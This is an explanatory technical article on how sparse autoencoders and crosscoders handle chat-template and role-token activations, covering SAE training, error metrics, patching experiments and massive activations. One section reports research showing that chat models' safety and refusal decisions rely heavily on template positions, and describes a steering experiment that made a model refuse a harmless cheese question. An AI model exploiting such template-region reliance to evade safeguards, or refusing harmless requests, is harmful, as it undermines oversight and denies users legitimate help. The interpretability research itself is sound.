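# Do sparse autoencoders faithfully decompose role tokens and chat template activations?

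## What are role tokens, and what does a sparse autoencoder do with them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal state. For each word or fragment of text, the model computes a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This is called superposition. An SAE is meant to undo the spreading by rewriting the list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing.

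Anthropic made the method popular in late 2023 with work on very small models. Within a year, Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) had released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Nearly all of these SAEs were trained on activations from base models, which only predict text. Most people, however, use chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and converse. A chat model's input includes tokens that mark who is speaking, and these rarely appear in web text. It is unclear whether SAEs faithfully represent the model's state at those tokens. This matters because much safety research looks for refusal, deception or harmful intent at these positions.

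### A conversation, token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's *Tokenizer* tutorial splits "Derinkuyu is an underground city." into eight tokens, three of them for the name of the town. A conversation has to become one such sequence too, and the chat template does this job: it is a fixed format that wraps each message and marks whose it is. Suppose a user types "Hi" and a Gemma 2 chat model answers "Hello", an exchange that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, also write out. The model processes these tokens:

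| Position | Token | Comes from | Vocabulary item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker | template | reserved |
| 2 | start-of-turn marker | template | reserved |
| 3 | "user" | template | ordinary |
| 4 | newline | template | ordinary |
| 5 | "Hi" | the user | ordinary |
| 6 | end-of-turn marker | template | reserved |
| 7 | newline | template | ordinary |
| 8 | start-of-turn marker | template | reserved |
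| 9 | "model" | template | ordinary |
| 10 | newline | template | ordinary |
| 11 | "Hello" | the model | ordinary |

Another end-of-turn marker and newline then close the reply. Nine of the eleven tokens in the table are template tokens, which the template supplies. Four of the nine are special tokens, reserved vocabulary items that ordinary text does not produce. "User" and "model" are the role tokens, since they mark whose turn it is.

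Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists "user" and "model" as control tokens alongside the turn markers, but the tokenizer reserves only the markers. The "user" at position 3 is the same vocabulary item as the one in a sentence about a user of a library. Training on web text therefore gives an SAE many examples of "user" and newlines, though in other contexts, and almost none of the turn markers. An error figure for "special tokens" may also leave out the role tokens, since they aren't reserved.

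According to *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the first Gemma models, a prompt without the chat format is out of distribution for the tuned model and will very likely produce worse text.

Other model families use different parts for the same purpose. In Llama 3, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a begin-of-text marker serves as BOS. Each turn has a header, in which two reserved markers enclose the role word ("system", "user" or "assistant"), followed by a blank line, the message and an end-of-turn marker. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes the ChatML format, in which a reserved marker opens the turn, followed by the role word, a newline, the message and a second reserved marker. The Qwen3 edition of that page, *核心概念* ("core concepts"), says that Qwen has no BOS token, so a conversation opens directly with a turn marker. It also says that Qwen's base models have not learned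 the chat template. Formats also change between versions of one family. Gemma 2 has only the two roles in the table, whereas Gemma 4 has new turn markers and a system role, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

### The vector behind the token

The model turns each token into a vector, which has 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each of that model's 26 layers reads the vector and adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. Most of the SAEs discussed here take these activations as input. Lieberum and colleagues call the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Each layer contributes a small part of the sum, so a fairly large error in one layer's output may do little harm. An error of the same proportion in the residual stream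 affects everything computed from it.

Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "model" (position 9) can therefore carry a lot of information unrelated to that word, including the content of the user's message. Only the template precedes positions 1 to 4, so their activations are the same in every conversation that begins this way. An SAE therefore has only one vector to reconstruct at position 4, whereas the vector at position 10, the last one before the reply, varies with the user's message.

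### Encoder, decoder, loss

Given an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, an SAE computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It compares $x$ with each of $M$ patterns, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, adds an offset to each result, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each of the $M$ entries is a latent. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active latent by its own direction, then sums the products and a fixed offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues avoid the word because it also refers to the concepts the model supposedly represents, and nobody has established that the two are the same.

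Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its usual form, apart from optional extra terms, as

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The difference $x-\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for using fewer latents. Shu and colleagues point out that without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything.

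SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original ReLU SAE uses $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$ and takes $S$ to be the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 norm). That penalty charges for strength as well as for number, so it pulls active latents below their proper values, an effect known as shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU, the design behind Gemma Scope, gives each latent a threshold $\theta$ of its own:

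$$\sigma(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the number of active latents. A tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes nothing, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from cases where $z$ falls in a narrow window around the threshold. A TopK SAE activates exactly $k$ latents at every token, whether it is a template newline or a rare surname, whereas with JumpReLU the number can vary from token to token.

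A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, $x=(3,\,1,\,3)$, and a dictionary of four directions of length one:

$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8),\quad d_3=(0,\,0.8,\,-0.6),\quad d_4=(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0).$$

If the encoder uses the same four directions with no offsets, their dot products with $x$ are 3, 3, −1 and 1. TopK with $k=2$ and JumpReLU with every threshold at 2 both keep $d_1$ and $d_2$. The reconstruction is $3d_1+3d_2=(3,\,1.8,\,2.4)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0,\,-0.8,\,0.6)$ with squared length 1, compared with 19 for $x$. The remainder points opposite to $d_3$. Latent activations cannot be negative, so $d_3$ cannot represent it, and no other latent in this dictionary points in that direction. A plain ReLU would also keep $d_4$, which reduces the squared error to 0.72 but uses a third active latent.

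Suppose the labels on $d_1$ and $d_2$ are "greeting" and "start of a line". Someone reading the list of active latents would see a greeting at the start of a line. If the information about whose turn it is lies along the remainder, it won't appear in the list.

### How an SAE learns

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on activations from the kind of text used to pretrain base models. Gemma Scope used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. *Llama Scope* (2024), a comparable suite for Llama 3.1 8B, used SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web pages. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the standard way of preparing such text, which they call block training. Researchers join the documents end to end, cut the result into equal blocks of, say, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, run the blocks through the language model and collect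 the activations. The cuts can fall anywhere, so a block may start mid-sentence, and an activation may carry traces of an unrelated document earlier in the block. Context length and packing vary between studies. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on contexts of only 64 tokens, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma 2 2B that used no packing and processed each document separately, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

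The next step is to shuffle the activations. Li and colleagues collect them in a buffer, shuffle them, send half to the SAE, and refill the buffer with new ones. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in buckets of about a million and trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, in batches of 4,096. The SAE receives only a vector, with no record of which token it came from or which tokens surrounded it. Role tokens have no separate setting, so the newline after "model" goes through the same encoder, dictionary and sparsity rule as a comma in a news article.

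Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch, so every activation is weighted equally, whatever its token. A type of token therefore shapes the dictionary roughly in proportion to how often it occurs and how large the autoencoder's errors on it are. Turn markers almost never occur in web text, and they are a small minority even in chat data. A Gemma exchange of two 200-token messages contains 11 template tokens out of 411, under 3 per cent.

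How activations are scaled can also affect these tokens. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by the same number, which preserves their relative lengths, while Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length. Some template positions produce unusually long vectors, called massive activations. These could contribute heavily to the squared loss under the first method, but no more than other vectors under the second.

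### The scores

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared reconstruction error averaged over many activations. Papers differ on whether they also divide by the number of dimensions, as Li and colleagues do, and on how they scale the activations beforehand, so raw values seldom carry over from one paper to another. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the problem of scale by comparing the SAE with a lazy guess that always answers with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

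$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the average activation. In the toy case, if the average activation were $(1,1,1)$, that guess would miss $x$ by a squared distance of 8, and the two-latent SAE would miss it by 1. If $x$ were typical, the FVU would be 0.125. Some papers, such as *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), instead report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. None of these numbers means much without L0, the average number of active latents per token, because an SAE can nearly always improve its accuracy by using more latents.

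The remaining scores look at what the language model does. Splicing means replacing the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of a forward pass and letting the later layers carry on from there. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the rise in this loss after splicing is the delta loss. A related score, loss recovered, places the result on a scale between the intact model and a model whose activation has been set to zero. With $H$ for the average loss, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it, in effect, as

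$$\frac{H_{\text{zero}}-H_{\text{spliced}}}{H_{\text{zero}}-H_{\text{original}}}.$$

This number makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost anything looks good in comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent, yet with that SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

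Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of next-token probabilities before and after. With $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the altered one, Minder and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t q(t)\,\log\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}.$$

The KL divergence can pick up changes that the delta loss misses. Suppose that at the newline before a reply, the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to "Sure", 40 per cent to "Here" and 10 per cent to "I", as in "I can't help with that". If splicing in the SAE swaps the last two probabilities and the text continues with "Sure", the delta loss is exactly zero, although a refusal has become four times as likely. The KL divergence is about 0.42. Researchers normally average all of these scores over thousands of positions, so errors on a handful of template tokens can easily go unnoticed.

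### Three senses of "faithful"

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when the reconstruction error is small "in some suitable sense". MSE and FVU measure this error, which is a difference between vectors. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the word for how well the SAE preserves the model's original behaviour, which the splicing scores measure. Someone who reads the active latents to find out what a model is representing also needs the latents to mean what their labels say.

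Labels usually come from another language model. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, this model receives passages where a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then receives new passages, some that activate the latent and some picked at random, and uses only the description to predict which ones activate it. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The test covers only the kind of text the passages come from, so a high score on web pages is little evidence about what the latent does at a turn marker.

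An SAE can be faithful in one of these senses and not in another. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs on single layers' outputs, but a consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream. An SAE could also, in principle, reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything about them. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could do this by having a separate latent for every activation.

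In practice the problem is milder, but SAEs that reconstruct better can still have worse latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing worse. Karvonen and colleagues had already seen the same pattern for Matryoshka SAEs on real language models.

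Splicing scores also don't establish whether an SAE's directions are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions start out random and can move only slightly during training. After splicing, these constrained versions came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them. None of these comparisons tests chat template tokens separately, but there is no obvious reason why the three senses of faithfulness should coincide more at a role token than in ordinary prose.

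## What information does a chat model keep at its template tokens?

The activations at the five template tokens between a user's message and the reply can carry information about that message. Researchers have studied how much this information affects the reply, mainly by comparing a chat model with its base model.

### How a summary can form there

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In Gemma and similar models it is causal, which means that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. At position $i$, one attention unit computes

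$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the activation at position $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Suppose a user asks "How do I bake bread without yeast?" The activation at "bread" cannot reflect the missing yeast, however many layers the model has, because "without yeast" comes later. The question mark is the first token that can draw on the whole message. The five template tokens after it can do so too.

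The model predicts the first reply token from the final activation at the last template token, the newline after "model", and predicts each later token from the final activation at the token before it. Every reply token can also attend to earlier positions, so it can get information about the user's request either directly from the words of the message or from a template token where earlier layers have already gathered a summary. Using the template token this way takes at least two layers, one to bring the information there and a later one to pass it on to the reply token.

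The architecture doesn't require a model to pass information about the message through the template tokens, and the reply tokens can always attend to the message directly. Experiments are needed to determine whether a summary forms at the template tokens and whether the reply depends on it.

### Latents that only the chat model uses

Minder and colleagues set out to find what chat training adds to a model. Their tool was the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, in this case the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took activations from layer 13 of 26, on a mixture of web text and chats. For each token, the crosscoder reads both models' activations and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each latent, but every latent has two directions, one per model:

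$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

A latent is called chat-only if its base direction has a length close to zero, so that it contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Such a latent may represent something that chat training introduced.

The original crosscoder's L1 penalty produces many false candidates. For each latent, the penalty is its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. When a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero. The penalty also doesn't favor shared latents over separate ones. A shared latent with strength 2 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, and a pair of separate latents, one for each model, adds 2 + 2 = 4. Minder and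 colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, here an average of 100 per token. A shared latent then takes up one of those places instead of the two needed for a separate pair.

A latent is falsely classed as chat-only if its chat direction, suitably rescaled, also accounts well for the base model's activations. By this test, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were false, compared with 1 of 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

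About 40 per cent of those 134 latents fire mainly on template tokens. In an earlier version of the study, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, add that for 67 per cent of them at least a third of all activations fall there. Template tokens made up under 3 per cent of the 411-token exchange counted earlier, so even the lower shares in this selection are high:

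| The latent is active when | Share of its activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| the model has just refused | 96.6% |
| the user asks for a detailed answer | 93.3% |
| someone has made a joke | 68.3% |
| the user asks for a rewrite | 58.7% |
| the message is generally sensitive | 48.0% |
| the user states something false (first latent) | 47.5% |
| the user asks for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
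| the user states something false (second latent) | 16.0% |

The latent for detailed answers tracks how long an answer the user wants. Its activation peaks at 82 when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe and at 20 for a "super short" one, and it stays at zero for a recipe in one sentence. Nearly all of its activations fall on template tokens, so the model represents the requested length at positions whose text never changes. The latent at the top of the table activates after the model has declined a request, so template tokens can also carry information about the model's previous message.

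A crosscoder can find such latents only if its training text contains the template. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained one on the same two models and layer without the chat template, because they wanted both models to receive identical, natural input. They suspected that some chat-specific latents fire more often on the control tokens. Of their crosscoder's 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in the comparable L1 crosscoder from Minder and colleagues. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary both contributed to the gap.

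However, the chat-only latents are a very small part of the dictionary. Of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents, 62,373 have directions of similar length in both models. These shared latents may also carry a great deal of information at template tokens, which the 40 per cent figure does not include.

### Patching the template tokens

A latent can be active at a token without affecting the reply, so Minder and colleagues tested the activations themselves. They ran the base and chat models up to layer 13 on 512 conversations whose replies the chat model had generated. They then combined the chat model's activations at every template token with the base model's activations at every other token. They ran the chat model's remaining layers on this hybrid and used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. The template activations came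 from an ordinary run of the chat model, so they included any information its first layers had carried over from the user's message.

For the early part of the reply, the test covers tokens 2 to 10. It excludes token 1 because the model predicts that token directly from the last template token, where the hybrid contains the unaltered chat activation, so the divergence would be close to zero whatever the other positions contained.

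The table below compares this patch with several others. For the rows that involve latents, Minder and colleagues started from the base activations and switched the chosen latents from their base directions to their chat directions at every token. The two halves come from the 3,176 latents that rank as most specific to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Values marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage reductions.

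| Activations at layer 13 | KL, full replies | KL, reply tokens 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model everywhere | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Less chat-specific half of the latents switched | 0.267 | about 0.98 |
| More chat-specific half switched | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| Chat model at template tokens, base elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| All latents switched | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

Restoring the template tokens alone removes about 52 per cent of the early divergence. A conversation with one user message has only nine of these tokens before the reply, yet patching them works about as well as switching more than 1,500 latents at every position. Over full replies, the patch removes only about 15 per cent of the divergence, probably in part because the replies are fixed in advance. By the fiftieth token, the reply is already recognisable as a recipe or an apology, and the model can use that text even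 if the template activations are wrong.

Base models have had almost no training on turn markers, so their activations at those tokens may be of little use to the chat model's later layers. If so, patching in the chat activations would help by making the markers usable as well as by restoring a summary of the message. The test cannot separate these two effects because it patches the five tokens after the message together with the conversation's opening tokens, which come before the message and so cannot contain information about it. Patching in template activations from a different conversation would help to separate them, because those activations would make the markers usable but carry the wrong summary. The latent for detailed answers shows that the template tokens hold some information about the message, but not how much of the 52 per cent that information explains.

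About half of the early gap and most of the full-reply gap remain, so much of chat behaviour depends on activations at ordinary words. The baseline also leaves out part of the difference between the models. Minder and Dumas put the divergence between the complete base and chat models at 1.69 over the early tokens and 0.482 over full replies. Feeding base activations into the chat model's upper layers reduces these figures by about 40 per cent before any patching. Those layers evidently account for much of the change from base model to chat model, and a test at layer 13 does not measure what they add at the template tokens.

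The patching result also comes from one model with 2 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues repeated their comparison of L1 and BatchTopK on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but replaced several template tokens with ordinary strings, such as a row of hash signs, because Llama has very different embeddings for some of them. The repetition supports their diagnosis of the L1 penalty but is weak evidence about template tokens in larger models.

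### What the crosscoder misses

Minder and colleagues used the same set-up to ask how much of the difference between the two models their dictionary had captured. In one version, the hybrid activation combines the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model with the base model's reconstruction error. In the other, it combines the reconstruction of the base model with the chat model's error:

$$h_{\text{all}}=\tilde h^{\text{chat}}+\varepsilon^{\text{base}},\qquad h_{\text{error}}=\tilde h^{\text{base}}+\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}.$$

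If the dictionary had captured everything that matters, $h_{\text{all}}$ would behave like the chat model and $h_{\text{error}}$ would be no better than the base activation. Over full replies, the reconstruction removed 59 per cent of the divergence, and the error alone removed slightly more. The two figures can sum to more than 100 per cent because KL divergence is not proportional to the change in the activation.

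The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations. The unexplained 13 per cent thus contained at least as much of what distinguishes the chat model's behaviour as the part the crosscoder represented. This is consistent with earlier findings that SAE errors affect a model's output.

The result was different for the early tokens, where the reconstruction removed 78 per cent of the divergence, and the error removed 45 per cent with the BatchTopK crosscoder and 52 per cent with the L1 crosscoder. The template tokens also matter most at the start of the reply, but the experiment replaced the activations at every position, so the good result could owe as much to the user's words as to the template tokens. It also came from a dictionary trained on chats in the template format, whereas most published SAEs were not trained on such chats.

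In a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the crosscoder team trained ordinary SAEs on the difference between the base and chat models' activations. The reconstruction from such an SAE recovered 88 per cent of the gap, and the SAE's error recovered 30 per cent. A sparse dictionary could therefore capture much of what the crosscoder had left in its error. A crosscoder favours latents that help reconstruct both models, whereas an SAE trained on the difference can use its whole dictionary for what changed.

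### Refusal after the user's message

Safety behaviour is the best-studied example of a decision that depends on these positions. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the stretch between the instruction and the reply the template region. They found that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered there, and that this is widespread across safety-trained chat models. They consider this a weakness and report promising results from detaching the safety mechanisms from the template. Their work covers only safety, but it includes more models than the patching experiment on Gemma.

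*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the safety of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with different amounts of the template present. The results change with the amount of template, far more for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma. This behavioural test is weaker evidence about where a decision is stored, because a prompt with part of its template missing is unfamiliar input and could disturb a chat model in many ways.

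Minder and colleagues describe four crosscoder latents that respond to different kinds of objectionable request, with between 27 and 54 per cent of each latent's activations falling on template tokens. To test whether such latents affect the reply, the researchers added two of them to the activations of a harmless prompt, "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety among its reasons. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned against generalising about groups of people. Both replies eventually discussed cheese. The researchers added the latents across the whole input, so the experiment shows that the latents can change the reply, but not that adding them at the template tokens alone would be enough.

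Many other studies read refusal from the activation at a single position. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is conventionally the last token of the prompt, which in Gemma's format is the newline after "model". Earlier researchers had found that activations for harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it accepts form separate clusters. The difference is therefore easy to detect, but it could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal or both.

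Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request. A model can also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026) later used this distinction in a fine-tuning method that links the two directions at both prompt and response positions.

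Labels for latents at the last template token have the same ambiguity. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the test set and answers every harmless one, a latent for harm and a latent for refusal will be active on exactly the same prompts. To distinguish them, the test set needs harmless requests that the model refuses or harmful ones that it answers.

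## Why might an SAE trained on web text fail at these positions?

At least five causes could make an SAE's reconstruction poor at a template token. Li and colleagues measured the error on the special tokens of instruct models, but a large error there could come from any of them. The causes call for different remedies, and the evidence for them varies:

| Cause | Why the error would be large | Evidence at template tokens |
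|---|---|---|
| Absence | Web text hardly contains the token, so no latent fits it | Inferred from rare ordinary tokens |
| Weight | Template tokens make up a tiny share of the training loss | Inferred from arithmetic |
| Size | Some tokens have extremely long vectors | Measured at BOS, not at turn markers |
| Density | The vector holds more than the allowed latents can express | Inferred from plain text |
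| Change | Chat training adds directions that the dictionary lacks | New directions measured, their loss in a base-model SAE inferred |

### Absence: tokens that web text lacks

Much of an activation reflects the token at that position. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared activations from 38,000 prompts with those of single tokens preceded only by BOS. In every model and layer they tested, the activation at the end of a prompt closely resembled one of these single-token activations. The prompt's own last token was often nearly the best match.

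SAEs learn this regularity. In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of latents largely reconstruct common single tokens. Tokens that occur more often in web text have smaller reconstruction errors and activate fewer latents. The most common tokens have their own latents, while rarer ones share latents with tokens of similar meaning.

Dooms and Wilhelm then added a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector $w_t$ for each vocabulary item $t$:

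$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}+w_t.$$

The table supplies a typical vector for the token, so the latents only have to represent what the context adds. SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones while using about 25 per cent fewer active latents. In a short test on the larger Pythia 1.4B, splicing in an ordinary SAE at layer 12 raised the cross-entropy loss by 7.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for one with the table.

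Turn markers are at the rare end of this frequency curve. An SAE trained on web text has to approximate them with latents that fit other tokens, and any latents it has for "user" and the newline fit the way those tokens appear in web text. This is all inference, because Dooms and Wilhelm tested no chat tokens.

An SAE with no latent for turn markers can still reconstruct the activation at one well if it resembles the activation at a paragraph break. The SAE will then use its latents for paragraph breaks, and their labels will mislead the reader. The argument is also weaker for the last newline before a reply, where much of the important information depends on the user's message. A lookup table would supply only the average vector for that newline, which contains no information about the particular message.

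### Weight: a dozen tokens among 600

Training on chats puts the missing tokens in front of the SAE, but the loss still averages over all positions. Take a conversation of 600 tokens, 12 of them from the template. Suppose the squared error is 1 at each ordinary token and 5 at each template token. The average is

$$\frac{588\times 1+12\times 5}{600}=1.08.$$

A fivefold error on the template thus raises the loss by only 8 per cent. Halving that error would lower the loss by 0.05, as would reducing the error on ordinary tokens by about 5 per cent. With a limited dictionary, training will often favour the ordinary tokens.

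Template tokens are still more frequent than most words. A 600-token conversation with a single exchange in Gemma's format contains two start-of-turn markers, or one in every 300 tokens. An SAE trained on chats should therefore learn the marker's typical vector quickly. The information that varies between conversations is harder to learn. If one conversation in 100 contains a refusal, and a latent for refusal would be useful at five template tokens in each of those, it would help at only one token in 12,000.

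This calculation follows from the loss function, but it does not show how much error the low weight causes in practice. One could measure this by training two SAEs on the same chats, counting template positions more heavily in one of them, and comparing their errors at those positions. The calculation also assumes that all vectors have similar lengths, which is badly wrong for some template tokens.

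### Size: massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied residual stream entries that are far larger than the rest. They call an entry massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces at most four massive entries out of about 40,000 in a middle layer. These always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

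The values barely change from one text to another. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four entries to zero, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite. When they set the entries to their average values instead, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. The entries therefore carry almost no information about the text, but the model needs their constant values.

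The constant affects attention. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so they can't all be zero even when no token has useful information for the head. Much of the weight then goes to the tokens with massive activations. Tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the large values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, act as an amplifier. For an affected dimension $k$, the output is approximately

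$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^{\top}\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the block's normalised input, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number, and $s$ is a trigger direction that all affected dimensions share. An input aligned with $s$ produces huge values, and most other inputs produce almost none. Later layers add little in these dimensions, so the values persist until a block near the end cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

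The first token aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. Over 98 per cent of vocabulary items produce massive activations in the first position, but they rarely do elsewhere. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues add that training might favour these positions because every later token can attend to the first one, and because delimiters carry little meaning that could be lost.

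Chat templates contain several newlines and, in many model families, start with BOS. These tokens are obvious candidates for massive activations, but models differ in which tokens produce them. Llama 2 7B and its chat version both have massive activations at the first token and the first full stop or newline. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, BOS produces them even in the middle or at the end of a sentence, but full stops do not. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them in Gemma 2 2B and 9B only when the input included BOS. These tests used plain text, so they cover BOS and newlines but not turn markers.

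Whether a token attracts attention is also a poor guide to the length of its vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common attention sinks are fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. Sinks can also carry information. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined image generators that use language models to encode the user's text. Chat template tokens were the dominant sinks in these models and helped to convey what the image should contain. A turn marker in a chat model could likewise attract attention, have a vector of ordinary length and carry information about the message.

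### What a long vector does to the encoder

An encoder's thresholds are fixed, so they suit vectors of the length it was trained on. Consider a JumpReLU SAE in two dimensions with three latents, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0.8,\,0.6),\quad d_3=(0.8,\,-0.6).$$

Every threshold is 2. For $x=(2.4,\,0)$ the dot products are 2.4, 1.92 and 1.92, so only $d_1$ is active and the reconstruction is exact. If the vector is ten times as long, the dot products become 24, 19.2 and 19.2, and all three latents pass the threshold. The reconstruction is then $(54.72,\,0)$ instead of $(24,\,0)$, an error larger than the vector itself, and two of the three active latents are false positives.

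TopK with $k=1$ would still select only $d_1$, because scaling a vector doesn't change the order of the dot products when the encoder has no offsets. But massive activations also change a vector's direction. If a latent's encoder has a weight of 0.01 in the affected dimension, an entry of 2,600 adds 26 to its score, which can push an unrelated latent into the top $k$.

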